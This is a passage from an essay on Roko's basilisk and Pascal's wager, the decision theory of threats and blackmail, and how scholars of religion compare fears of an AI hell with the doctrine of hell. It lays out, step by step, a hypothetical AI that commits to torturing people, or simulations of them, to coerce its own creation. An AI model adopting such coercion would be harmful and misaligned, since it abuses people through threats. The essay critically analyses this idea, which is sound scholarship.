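Simmons's Sol Weintraub takes a similar stand for a time. His daughter Rachel is growing younger every day and will soon reach the moment of her birth. In his dreams, a voice orders him to sacrifice her, as God ordered Abraham to sacrifice Isaac. He refuses for years and decides that people should not make such offerings to any god. He finally hands the baby to the Shrike because Rachel asks him to in a dream, and because he has come to think that Abraham was testing God to see whether God would stop the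 knife.

Alyosha replies to Ivan that Christ can forgive everyone for everything because he gave his own innocent blood. This addresses who has the right to forgive the general, but not whether anyone should have let the dogs loose. Other believers point out that returning the ticket does nothing for the girl in the outhouse. If there is no God, she may never be compensated for that night. This is a good reason to hope that God exists, and Ivan could share that hope without withdrawing his complaint.

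Marilyn McCord Adams, an American philosopher and Episcopal priest, accepted much of what Ivan says. In *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* (1999), she wrote about evils so terrible that those who suffer or commit them have reason to doubt whether their lives can be a great good to them on the whole. Her examples include slow starvation, torture meant to break up someone's personality, and the kind of child abuse that Ivan describes. AM starves all five of its captives and has largely broken up Benny's personality.

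Adams thought that general reasons such as free will were not enough in these cases. Someone whose life has been ruined by torture gains nothing from hearing that the world is better overall. To be good to that person, God has to make their own life worth living. Adams believed that God can do this by joining their suffering to his own on the cross, so that in the end they would not wish it out of their lives. She did not claim to know why he had allowed the suffering.

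A survivor might be glad of her life, torture included, and still think that nobody should have allowed the torture. Adams could accept this, because she was trying to show how God could be good to the victims, not to find a reason for their suffering that would satisfy Ivan. Her answer requires an afterlife, since many victims die before their lives are made good again. It also rules out eternal conscious torment, because the damned would suffer a horrendous evil that God never put right. Adams therefore concluded that God must save everyone in the end.

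## Roko's basilisk and Pascal's wager

Ellison and Simmons wrote about machine gods in fiction, but in July 2010 a man calling himself Roko described one that he thought might someday torment real people, and asked what they should do about it. He posted the idea on LessWrong, an online forum about artificial intelligence and how to reason better. People later named it Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument supposedly puts a person in danger.

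### The argument step by step

Roko started from two ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong. One was that people should build a superintelligent AI that wants whatever humanity would want if it had thought things through. The other was a theory of rational choice that can give an agent reason to keep a promise even when keeping it no longer brings any benefit. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, a page from LessWrong's own wiki, and RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, which is by critics of the forum, agree on most of the argument:

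1. People may one day build a superintelligent AI that wants the best for humanity.
2. It could save an enormous number of lives, so it would want people to build it as early as possible. About 150,000 people die every day.
3. It cannot send orders into the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to punish those who didn't help, they have a reason to help.
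4. So it may commit itself to punishing people who knew about the threats to humanity's survival and gave less than all their spare income to reduce them.
5. If those people are dead by then, it could make accurate simulations of them and punish those.
6. People who have thought about this argument are the likeliest targets, because the threat can only influence someone who has thought of it.

The claim that the AI could punish dead people by simulating them assumes that a copy of a person is that person. Christians who believe in hell expect God to raise the sinner himself, but the AI would have to reconstruct a dead person's mind from surviving records. Someone who does not think a copy would be them has no selfish reason to fear its torture, though they might still feel sorry for it. The AI could punish people who were still alive when it was built without copying them.

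Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but thought it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning that it might produce the most good overall. He concluded that nobody should build an AI with these goals, and he wanted a design that could not threaten the people trying to help. He also suggested a cheap way to escape punishment, which was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to donate any winnings. On one interpretation of quantum physics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so a ticket holder would win in at least one. Roko thought the buyer would then have kept their side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

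### The deletion and the dispute over distress

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told readers not to think about such AIs in enough detail to give the AIs a motive for blackmail. Within about four hours he had deleted Roko's post and the discussion under it. He wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and he banned the topic. The ban lasted until October 2015.

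Many people took the ban as proof that LessWrong believed the argument. Yudkowsky later denied ever believing it. He said he was shocked that Roko, thinking he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had immediately published it. He also worried that somebody might repair the argument, and he saw no reason to leave up a post that did its readers no good. He eventually called the deletion "a huge mistake". Roko wished he had never come across the ideas behind his post.

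It is unclear how many readers were distressed. Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute, the AI organisation connected with LessWrong, had had terrible nightmares. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* attributes Roko's sentence to Yudkowsky, who had quoted it before responding angrily. RationalWiki adds that its editors received emails from worried readers, some of whom knew that the idea was silly but could not stop thinking about it. The ban had made things worse for these readers because it removed the comments that explained what was wrong with the argument. The Alignment Forum page says that most users rejected the argument from the start, and that the ban is the only evidence anyone has offered to the contrary.

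In a 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong, 142 of the 1,606 people who answered a question about anxiety over the basilisk had felt some, and another 189 had too but said they worried about everything. The other 79 per cent had felt none. However, when asked for the longest time they had spent worrying about it, slightly more than half reported at least a few seconds. Most of these had worried for an hour or less, and 25 people had worried for a week or more. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the percentages may not apply to the whole forum. Still, the basilisk seems to have seriously upset a few people, while most of the others were not very frightened.

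### Pascal's wager as a table

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, made a similar argument about God in the *Pensées*, a collection of his notes published after his death. He thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, but that people have to live either as if he does or as if he doesn't, so they should compare what they stand to win and lose by each choice.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
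|---|---|---|
| Live as a believer | Infinite happiness in heaven | Some lost pleasures |
| Live as an unbeliever | Infinite misery in hell | Some extra pleasures |

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Even if the chance that God exists is one in a million, a millionth of an infinite happiness is still infinite, so it outweighs any finite pleasure. Pascal focuses on the happiness to be won, while many later versions of the argument emphasize hell more. He advised people who could not believe at will to act like believers, by taking holy water and having masses said, until they came to believe.

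The basilisk fits the same kind of table, but it needs an extra row.

| | The punishing AI is built | It is never built |
|---|---|---|
| Know about it and give everything | Lose all spare income, escape punishment | Lose all spare income |
| Know about it and give less | Terrible torment | Keep the money |
| Never hear about it | No punishment | Nothing changes |

People in the last row, who ignored the problem, fare best. Roko expected a world "of fun and plenty" for them, and a living hell for perhaps the less generous half of those who were trying to solve it. Someone who gave away half their spare income could therefore end up far worse off than someone who had never thought about it. A considerate believer in the basilisk would keep quiet, whereas Christians who believe in hell send missionaries. *Roko's Wager* (2022), a short story in Sci Phi Journal, calls this "a kind of reverse-evangelism".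 Luke's Gospel has a similar idea, though. The servant who knew what his master wanted and didn't do it gets many blows, while the one who didn't know gets few. AI and Faith mentions a LessWrong commenter who remembered the same concept from Sunday school.

The AI also differs from Pascal's God, whose existence doesn't depend on what people do, because it will exist only if people build it. If everyone ignored the threat, there might be no one to carry it out, and those who give in make the AI more likely to exist. It would punish people for not building it sooner, whereas AM hates them for having made it. The science fiction writer Charles Stross doubts that anyone alive now could bear much blame for the delay. If the AI emerges from a long series of programs that improve themselves, he says, punishing us would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee him.

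Roko's AI is meant to be benevolent, which makes it more like Pascal's God than like AM. Roko reasoned that a threat could save 150,000 lives if it brought the AI into being one day earlier, and that the AI might have to torment some people to make the threat credible. Like the machine god in Simmons's novels, it would use pain as a tool, but for a much better purpose. Ivan Karamazov would presumably still reject the bargain. Yudkowsky objected that torture and blackmail are contrary to human values, so an AI that used them would not be benevolent.

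### An AI with the opposite rule

The usual objection to Pascal, called the many-gods objection, is that he considered only one god. The French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could argue the same way. There might even be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. The objection applies to the basilisk at least as well.

Suppose that people would lose 100 units of happiness by giving away all their spare income, and a million by being tormented. Suppose too that there is one chance in 1,000 that the future contains an AI that torments people who knew about it and didn't help. The expected loss from keeping the money is a thousandth of a million, or 1,000 units. This is more than the 100 units lost by giving it away, so the threat gives people a reason to donate.

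Another possible AI would punish the people who did help. If it also has one chance in 1,000 and only one of the two can exist, the expected losses are as follows.

| | Only the basilisk is possible | The opposite AI is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Give everything | 100 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Keep the money | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two threats cancel out, leaving only the cost of giving. If the torments were infinite, the expected loss would be infinite either way, and the table would no longer give a reason to prefer either choice.

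The two possibilities cancel only if they are nearly equally likely. With these figures, giving is worthwhile again if the basilisk is more likely than its opposite by more than one chance in 10,000. If the torment were a thousand times worse, a difference of one in ten million would be enough. A Christian can cite scripture and the testimony of believers as evidence that Pascal's God is more likely than a god who punishes faith, but nobody has comparable evidence about the basilisk.

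It is easy to think of motives for the opposite rule, punishing people for helping to build an AI, so a believer in the basilisk can't dismiss it as merely perverse. An AI with different goals would want people to stop helping the basilisk, and could threaten them for the same reason the basilisk does. RationalWiki suggests AM, which would not be grateful to its makers. In Sci Phi Journal's story, the engineers build the AI because they are afraid of it, and it punishes them for building it. Roko came to accept the many-gods objection in 2020.

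The threat also depends on several conditions. Someone must build this particular AI, it must be able to identify or reconstruct the people it blames, and it must have no better use for its resources. If ten independent conditions like these each had an even chance, the chance of all ten would be slightly below one in 1,000. Many of them seem to have much less than an even chance. A low probability would not have troubled Pascal, because his prize was infinite, but the basilisk's torment may be finite, in which case a small enough probability makes it negligible.

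### Why would it bother to punish anyone?

By the time the AI exists, people will already have helped create it or failed to. Torturing them would use resources and could not make the AI exist any sooner. Punishing a thief may deter other thieves, but the AI needs people to create it only once. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it will cause, therefore implies that the AI should not carry out the threat. Yudkowsky considered this the most obvious obstacle to Roko's argument.

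The argument from causal decision theory is less decisive than it looks, because the theory has trouble with some simpler cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the Alignment Forum version, they get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who follow causal decision theory both defect and get $1 each. But if the other player is an exact copy who is bound to make the same choice, the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and it seems better to cooperate.

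Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and a later theory by the cryptographer Wei Dai can recommend cooperating in such cases. Roughly, an agent following either theory picks the way of deciding that would serve it best, given that others may predict its decision. Slate Star Codex gives an example in which God asks a person for $5. In different circumstances God would have given them $1 million, but only if they were the sort of person who would hand over the $5 now. Most people would keep the $5, but someone designing an AI in advance would probably want it to pay.

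Threats can work in the same way. Suppose Alice lives before Bob, a computer program, but has read his code. She knows he will harm her interests unless she leaves him a large sum of money, so she may decide to pay. Bob gains nothing by carrying out the threat, but he may get the money because his code commits him to doing so. If the code let Alice off in the end, she would have known that too and had no reason to pay.

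This answers the objection in principle, but real people, unlike Alice, have no code to read and can only imagine what a future AI might do. The AI would do best if they believed the threat and it then avoided the effort of torturing anyone. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. The theologian John Tillotson, later Archbishop of Canterbury, had separated threats from their execution in a sermon of 1690. He said that God keeps his promises but is not obliged to carry out his threats, so the warnings of hell could deter people even if he relented.

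Alice could also refuse Bob's demand on principle. If she never gives in to blackmail and Bob's designers can predict this, they gain nothing by making him vengeful. In his first angry comment, Yudkowsky recommended accepting every beneficial trade with a distant AI and ignoring every threat. In a later discussion that was not about the basilisk, he imagined splitting some money with someone who insists on $6 or nothing for either of them, when he thinks $5 is that person's fair share. He would agree slightly less than five times in six, so that the demand brings in slightly less than $5 on average. The same policy would make most threats unprofitable, though no one has yet proved that an ideal decision theory would always resist blackmail.

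### How the retellings made it more like hell

Roko's post did not say how long the punishment would last. RationalWiki takes it to be very great but not infinite, and a benevolent AI would presumably want to inflict no more than the threat required. In popular versions it usually lasts forever. The Last Word on Nothing's *Who’s Afraid of Roko’s Basilisk?* has the AI torture its victims "for all eternity". The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* also makes the punishment eternal, and Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025) describes the threat as "eternal torment for disobedience". Disobedience is also new, since Roko's AI has given no orders. Most of these versions leave out his conclusion that people should not build such an AI, so his warning sounds like a demand for worship. The popular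 basilisk therefore has more in common with hell than Roko's original did.

In Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence*, the essayist Ed Simon compares Roko's basilisk to a sermon Jonathan Edwards gave in Enfield, Connecticut, on 8 July 1741. Edwards told the congregation that God abhorred them and could cast them into hell at any moment, and his listeners screamed and sobbed. Simon calls the LessWrong users "Digital Calvinists" because they too imagine an all-powerful being whose punishments seem evil only from a limited human point of view. He says both groups feel certain about how the world works but uncertain about their own place in it.

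The comparison fits the listeners better than the god. Edwards's God is furious with people who deserve hell, while Roko's AI isn't angry and wants something from the people it threatens. Calvinists also believe that nobody can earn salvation, because God decides whom to save. But a person could buy safety from the basilisk with a large enough donation, which is more like the indulgences that Protestant reformers attacked. Simon says that LessWrong's users fear the basilisk as much as the people in the Enfield pews feared God, but the 2016 survey suggests that most of them don't.

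### Beth Singler on implicit religion

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017), the anthropologist Beth Singler studies the basilisk as a religious idea. Her sources include Yudkowsky's comments, a screenshot of his reply to Roko, Reddit threads in which people try to refute the argument, wiki pages from LessWrong and RationalWiki, and press reports. These sources are good evidence of how people talked about the basilisk in public, but not of how many privately believed in it.

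Singler calls the basilisk an example of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns of thought or behaviour among people who do not call themselves religious. Her main example is their expectation that the Singularity, the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, will be a being with aims of its own. She finds this striking on a forum that treats religion as the opposite of rationality and makes fun of "Goddists". Its members insist that they are different from believers, yet they tell a story about a powerful judge who knows what everyone did and punishes them after death.

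Singler was more interested in how the forum draws the line between religious and secular than in whether the argument is right. In a 2016 summary of the paper, she said that it would not debate the logic or validity of the thought experiment. An idea can be implicitly religious in her sense without anyone secretly believing in God, and whether a religious origin would discredit the idea is a separate question.

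Singler writes of the basilisk's "debt" to older religious arguments, which is a stronger claim than saying it resembles them. Roko reached his conclusion through decision theory, and anyone who wonders how to deal with a powerful being that punishes people will probably end up with a table rather like Pascal's. Roko may still have picked up the idea of judgment after death from the culture around him, as the commenter did at Sunday school. In Farsight, Singler suggests more cautiously that people who speculate about such power use whatever analogies seem to suit it. She adds that in Europe and North America these mostly come from a Protestant idea of God.

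## What scholars of religion find in fears of an AI hell

A scholar who compares fears about AI with the fear of hell, or with the belief that the world is about to end, may be making any of four claims:

1. History: the fears descend from religion.
2. Structure: they have the same plot as religious stories.
3. Function: they do the same work for the people who hold them, such as giving comfort or a purpose.
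4. Rhetoric: people borrow religious language to persuade others.

Writers often treat these claims as one, but any of them can be true without the others. The first two fit Ellison's story fairly well, because he borrowed from Exodus and parodied its plot, but nobody looks to AM for comfort or purpose.

The historical claim needs evidence of how religion led to the fear, such as a book that someone read or a church they grew up in. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because people can arrive at the same idea separately. The most telling resemblances are in details that the argument about AI does not require, because people are less likely to come up with those independently. Roko's argument did not require eternal punishment, so the later writers who made it eternal probably had hell in mind.

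To show that two stories have the same plot, a scholar has to look for differences as well as similarities, and check whether the plot also fits other warnings. If it fits a warning about a volcano, it isn't distinctive of religion. To test the claim about function, scholars need to study people through interviews, observation or surveys. Religious language is easy to find, but scholars need evidence of someone's intentions to show that they chose it to persuade, and separate evidence to show that it worked.

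### Descent from ancient apocalypses

The best-known historical argument concerns heaven. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008) compared popular science books about robots with early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, the expectation of a coming catastrophe that ends the present order and often brings in a new one. In his account, the ancient writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. He found the same three features in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both are frustrated by slow brains and mortal bodies, and they expect people to escape these by uploading, or copying their minds into machines. Moravec calls the spread of machine intelligence across the universe a "Mind Fire", which is a kind of heaven despite its name. Geraci's 2010 book, also titled *Apocalyptic AI*, follows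 these ideas into online games such as Second Life.

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, write that Moravec and Kurzweil borrow their structure from texts such as Revelation and 4 Ezra, a Jewish apocalypse. Their most specific evidence is that Revelation and the robot books both end in two stages. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before it is finally destroyed and a New Jerusalem is created. In the robot books, technology first makes a paradise on Earth and then wipes out biological life.

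Anyone who expects machines to improve gradually will probably expect them to be useful before they are overwhelming, so this detail, which could suggest copying, has a more ordinary explanation.

The symposium, in the journal *Zygon*, came out of a 2018 conference in Bedford, England, on land that the Panacea Society, a religious community, had believed to be the original Garden of Eden. One contributor, Syed Mustafa Ali, objected that Geraci had left race and colonialism out of his history. In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen trace Silicon Valley's "techno-religion" to the Californian counterculture, including the *Whole Earth Catalog* and the Esalen Institute, rather than directly to the Bible.

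Documents and interviews are better evidence of a link between AI and religion than resemblance is. Arc's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* cites Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who called his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* and used the golem, a clay creature from Jewish mysticism, as his main metaphor for artificial intelligence. Wiener warned against the sin of using automation for private profit or nuclear war. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon who runs a company selling health supplements, told the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the coming technological singularity were the same thing in his mind. Epstein reports the conversation in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an extract from his book *Tech Agnostic* (2024). Wiener and Cannon both openly connected AI with religion, but neither was talking about hell.

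The evidence that hell itself came into these fears from religion is weaker. Singler told Farsight that people who speculate about the future pick up old religious ideas by "epistemic osmosis", without meaning to. The 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong makes this plausible. About 84 per cent of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only about 30 per cent came from families without any. Most of them could therefore have learned about hell at home, though this doesn't show that their worries about AI came from there.

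Fiction is a clearer route for religious ideas to enter these fears. One LessWrong user, frightened of endless torture by an AI, had read that chatbots sometimes say they are in pain. The user wondered whether chatbots might one day want revenge, which would be much like the scenario in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". Ellison took a good deal of AM from scripture, so some of what the user pictured had a religious source. But the worry began with what the chatbots said, and the user brought in the story as a comparison.

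### A plot in six stages

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot (2026) divides stories about the end of the world into six stages and finds each stage in talk about AI.

| Stage | In religion | In talk about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | People are disillusioned with a corrupt world | Human minds and bodies are flawed |
| Prophecy | Someone warns of a cataclysm | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
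| Tribulation | War, famine and disaster | People lose their jobs and society is in upheaval |
| Existential risk | Good and evil meet, with humanity's survival at stake | A superintelligence does not share human values |
| Intervention | A divine figure saves humanity | Researchers work out how to give it the right values |
| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom on Earth | Abundance, life on other planets, digital immortality |

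The story in the right-hand column combines the beliefs of people who disagree with each other. Enthusiasts supply most of the beginning and the end, and people who fear extinction supply the middle. For someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, the story stops at the fourth stage. Thelot writes that in both the religious and the AI versions, the cataclysm is necessary for paradise. People who warn of extinction don't usually think it is necessary for anything, so they want to prevent it.

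The plot is also very general. Thelot's own example of a secular intervention is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. The story of the ozone layer fits most of the stages too. Chemists warned that certain gases were destroying the layer, the damage grew, governments agreed to phase the gases out, and the layer began to recover. Thelot concludes that the warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", but a similar plot cannot establish that the warnings come from those anxieties.

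Thelot's tribulation ends and sorts the worthy from the unworthy, whereas hell begins after the sorting and nothing follows it. Thelot mentions the Last Judgment and asks who "gets to be saved by the machine", but the people left out in this essay are mainly too poor to enter the digital paradise, and nobody tortures them. Christians often think of the end of the world and the lake of fire together because Revelation contains both, but a person can believe in one without the other. Annihilationists, for example, expect a last judgment but deny that the torment afterwards goes on for ever.

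*There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater* (2024), an essay by Avery Isbrücker that Trothen and Mercer (2026) reprinted in *Theology and Science*, comes closer to discussing hell. It argues that apocalyptic thinking divides people into an Elect, who will be saved, and an Other, who will not. In Isbrücker's reading, Roko's basilisk judges and condemns everyone who did not work for it, and illustrates a fear that whoever monopolises moral power will use it for "mass torment". Isbrücker also suggests that people more often imagine themselves as the Other because so many stories about AI are grim.

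In Roko's own version, people who had never heard the argument were safe, so it does not divide people this way. If Isbrücker is right about why the basilisk frightens people, they are probably thinking of the popular version, in which the AI punishes everyone who fails to help.

### What the fear does for people

Epstein mainly argues that the computing world keeps recycling religious patterns because humans evolved them to deal with anxiety about life, death and the future. In his view, people find it comforting to feel in charge of their destiny, so they imagine that forces far beyond them are "both subject to our logic and interested in our thoughts". He calls the basilisk "AI hell" and says it includes the need to convert every unbeliever, although in Roko's version telling people about it endangers them.

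Epstein also describes the basilisk as a larger and more influential belief community than Way of the Future, the church the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered for the worship of an AI god. Levandowski said in 2023 that a couple of thousand people were joining him. Epstein gives no figure for the basilisk, and people can hear of a frightening argument without belonging to a community.

Predicting catastrophe may itself be comforting. Russell Johnson of the University of Chicago Divinity School suggests in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* that some believers find the end of the world reassuring because it proves God's power, and they are on God's side. He sees something similar in warnings about AI. Both kinds of prediction are usually conditional, in that at least some people will survive if they are faithful or if developers give AI the right values.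 This may well describe some people who talk about extinction, but Johnson argues from parallels and doesn't report asking any of them.

Singler's contribution to the *Zygon* symposium compares two groups. She observed the first in person at a two-day transhumanist conference, held in 2016 at an old British university. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The philosophical society that organised the conference had 681 members on Facebook, and 50 to 60 people came, mostly young white men studying philosophy or science. Singler joined the discussions and sat with the newcomers while a member explained the society's aims. She later kept the speakers and the place anonymous.

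The conference was about abolishing suffering. One speaker, whom Singler calls E, said there was a strong ethical duty to phase it out in every being that can feel, partly by redesigning people to be happier from birth. Audience members raised Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps the lower classes content. E replied that happier people would be more active and harder to dominate. When Singler suggested to the newcomers' group that their search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it. She still thinks such groups draw on religious language, perhaps without realising it.

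Singler's second group was LessWrong, where she mostly read without taking part. This suited an open forum, but it kept her from asking members what purpose their fear served. Her chief example of despair there is the basilisk, and much of her evidence is Yudkowsky's notice about the harm to readers. She also quotes a Twitter user who would choose not to have children if every child were going to suffer "in a Roko's basilisk way". She takes this as a sign that the idea affects people's life decisions, but the user was answering a hypothetical question.

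Singler concludes that anxiety underlies both the hope at the conference and the despair on the forum. She attributes this anxiety to what she calls "mind out of place". The anthropologist Mary Douglas had connected taboos with "matter out of place", and Singler thinks people are similarly disturbed when they perceive a mind where they don't expect one.

The idea is appealing, and it would explain why people on Twitter joke nervously about *The Terminator* when a robot jumps over a log. But it doesn't depend on religion, and it would apply equally to a harmless machine. Her broader conclusion is also hard to test, because if hope and despair are both signs of anxiety, it isn't obvious what attitude to AI would count as evidence against it.

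### One frightened reader

The LessWrong user who mentioned Ellison's story had written a post about suffering risks, saying that fear of them had severely disrupted the user's life for more than a month. The user feared that a superintelligent AI would torture humanity until the end of time. The user could not say why an AI would do this, but thought even a one-in-a-billion chance was too high given the harm, and called this a Pascalian bargain seen from the negative side.

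The post touched on suicide. The first person to reply said that so much about the risk was unknown that the ordinary reasons against suicide took precedence. They also pointed out that the poster's body was reacting as if the danger were immediate, and recommended slower breathing and a break from whatever set off the anxiety.

One person replied that evolution had made people worriers, and that an AI was far more likely to bring about unimaginable pleasure than endless torture. Another said there is also some chance that Christianity is true and unbelievers will suffer forever, but that it is small enough to ignore. The same commenter thought torturing people for eternity was a very specific goal for an AI to have, and that it was as easy to imagine one that gave everyone eternal bliss. The user thanked several commenters and said their answers had helped.

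Epstein's theory does not fit this case well, because the fear gave the writer no sense of control and no comfort. Fear of hell has also tormented many believers, so the writer's experience may have been similar to theirs. But a church that teaches people about hell normally teaches them how to avoid it, and this person had learned about the danger without learning of a way to escape it. The commenters supplied some of what a minister might have. They offered calm and a sense of proportion, and one suggested something useful to do, which was to tell the public about the risks of AI. A single post can't show how many people feel this way, and someone who is coping well has less reason to write one.

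### Hell as a means of persuasion

Another LessWrong post, *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, is the clearest evidence that anyone deliberately borrows from the idea of hell. It argues that warnings of extinction have failed because leaders are used to them and because the power to destroy the world can look like a prize to seize before a rival does, whereas pain is harder to ignore. The fear of hell moved medieval nobles to pay for cathedrals and monasteries and to risk their lives on crusades, so the post recommends making today's leaders imagine their own children suffering under a machine. People in the field often ask one another for their "P(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe, and the post proposes asking for "P(suffering)" as well.

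The writer admits that vast suffering is less likely than extinction and recommends talking about it partly because that may work better than talking about extinction. But the fear seems to be more than a tactic, because the writer also gives non-religious reasons for it, such as the possibility that one AI will threaten humans to blackmail another. The writer cites factory farms as proof that a system can cause terrible suffering without malice, and mentions hell as an example of what has frightened powerful people before.

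The historical example is less encouraging than it looks. The nobles already believed in hell, whereas the executives would first have to be convinced that a machine might torture anyone. The nobles' fear also led them to spend money and go on crusade, which makes it an odd precedent for restraint. An executive could respond similarly by endowing a safety institute and continuing to race.

One commenter objected that comparisons with hell would make people more likely to dismiss the risk as religious apocalypse in scientific language. The reply was that the audience had to include the Trump administration, so a connection with religion might strengthen the case. Each view may be right about a different audience.

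Better-known people also use religious language about AI, for different purposes. The Associated Press collected examples in *AI Apocalypse?*, a report in The Journal dated 29 August 2025. Geoffrey Hinton called AI "godlike" and said he wanted the public to pressure politicians. The investor Peter Thiel has argued that AI could help bring about the Antichrist. Kurzweil eventually agreed that AI was his religion. The physicist Max Tegmark, who wants stricter regulation, accused some companies of a "pseudoreligious pursuit" of an alternative God.

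Hinton uses the language to warn and Tegmark uses it to criticise, so it is not a reliable sign of belief. Geraci told the reporter that there is now a financial motive too, because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has an incentive to say that human-level AI is very close.

Isbrücker is more concerned that describing AI as a saviour or an overlord makes its progress seem inevitable and hides the companies and governments that own it. Isbrücker would prefer people to look at who builds these systems, with whose labour and for whose profit. This is a reasonable complaint about emphasis, but a person can worry about both an AI hell and who owns AI. Someone afraid that an AI will be used to torture people has every reason to ask who will own it.

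### Who writes about torment

Most of this scholarship is about extinction or salvation.

| Source | Main claim | What it discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Geraci | History | Salvation |
| Geraci and Robinson | History | Salvation, with some mention of extinction |
| The Immanent Frame | History | A robot god and an apocalypse |
| Thelot | Structure | Extinction and salvation |
| Religion News Service | Function | Extinction |
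| The Journal | Rhetoric | Extinction and salvation |
| Isbrücker | Structure and rhetoric | Mainly power, with a passage on torment |
| Epstein | Function | Torment and immortality |
| Singler | Function | Torment and salvation |
| *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* | Rhetoric | Torment |

The three scholars who write about torment, Epstein, Isbrücker and Singler, all use the basilisk as their example. Singler told Farsight that it represents the "eternal tormentor model of AI". The basilisk is the example most likely to resemble hell, because it has a judge, an offence and a punishment. A war between AIs that caused enormous suffering by accident would have none of these, and a scholar who started with such a war might have found much less religion in it.

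A criticism of apocalyptic thinking does not automatically apply to fears of torment. Geraci attributes the appeal of uploading to the wish to escape death. But for someone afraid of endless suffering, death is the escape, and a machine could use uploading to prevent it. A wish for immortality might explain belief in Moravec's future, in which machines use copied minds to save people, but it can hardly explain dread of Roko's AI, which uses them to punish people.

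The complaint that frightening talk about AI is really advertising is also hard to apply to fears of an AI hell. Johnson describes a Super Bowl commercial in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, killing him in several ways. Johnson thinks such scenes make a product seem powerful. A company might gain from a joke like that, but it would find it much harder to sell an assistant that could keep its owner in agony.

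### How much counts as religion?

Some of these comparisons succeed partly because the writers define religion so broadly. Geraci and Robinson write that people who advocate a future of cyborgs and uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work". In *The Prophet and the Algorithm*, Minakov goes further and finds religion in the concept of a threat to human existence, because it depends on the assumption, shared by ancient prophets, that history can end. But history can end, since species die out and astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable one day. A definition of religion that includes the astronomers' forecast would also include almost any strong concern about the future.

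Geraci also told the Associated Press that human beings are "deeply, profoundly, inherently religious". If he is right, scholars should find religion among people who think fears of AI are nonsense as well as among people who hold those fears.

Scholars can reply that a broad definition helps them notice things that atheists would not call religious. Singler compares Christian tithes to the pledge effective altruists make to give at least a tenth of their income to the causes that do the most good. The likeness is real, and the shared figure of a tenth is probably not a coincidence. But people who share one religious habit do not necessarily share the rest, including a belief in damnation.

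Singler points out that comparisons between AI and God usually start from a very reduced idea of God, as a being who knows everything, can do anything and may or may not be good. Almost any sufficiently advanced machine would fit that description. The idea of hell can be reduced in the same way. If the word means only terrible suffering with no way out, then factory farms are already hells, though they are nothing like God's punishment of sinners, since the animals have done nothing wrong and nobody is angry with them.

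## Whether the resemblance to hell weakens the worry

Someone who notices how closely an AI hell resembles the old one may decide that the fear is nonsense. Written out in steps, the reasoning might be:

1. The fear that AI will cause vast suffering closely resembles the doctrine of hell.
2. It resembles the doctrine because people took it from there.
3. The doctrine is false.
4. So AI will not cause vast suffering.

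This is an example of the genetic fallacy, judging a belief true or false only by where it came from. The German chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Benzene molecules are rings, even though a dream is poor evidence for that. A false belief can also lead to a true one. A child who is afraid of witches may think a wood is dangerous, and be right because there are wolves in it.

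A more careful critic could leave out the claim that hell does not exist and settle for a weaker conclusion:

1. The fear that AI will cause vast suffering closely resembles the doctrine of hell.
2. People whose culture has long taught them about hell would fear an AI hell whether or not AI was likely to create one.
3. If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it.
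4. So the fact that people fear an AI hell is no evidence that AI is likely to create one.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, and it is a serious one. It can undermine a reason for the worry without showing that the worry is false. In the same way, a smoke alarm that goes off at random gives no evidence about whether there is a fire.

The second premise is the doubtful one. Scholars make four claims about religion and AI, concerning history, structure, function and rhetoric. Only the claims about history and function could do much to support the premise, and there is little evidence for either when it comes to torment. Most people who grow up hearing about hell never worry about a computer torturing anyone, so the culture cannot be enough by itself to cause the worry. It may still make people somewhat more likely to worry, in which case their worry would be weak evidence of a real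 danger rather than no evidence.

### How much the imagery could matter

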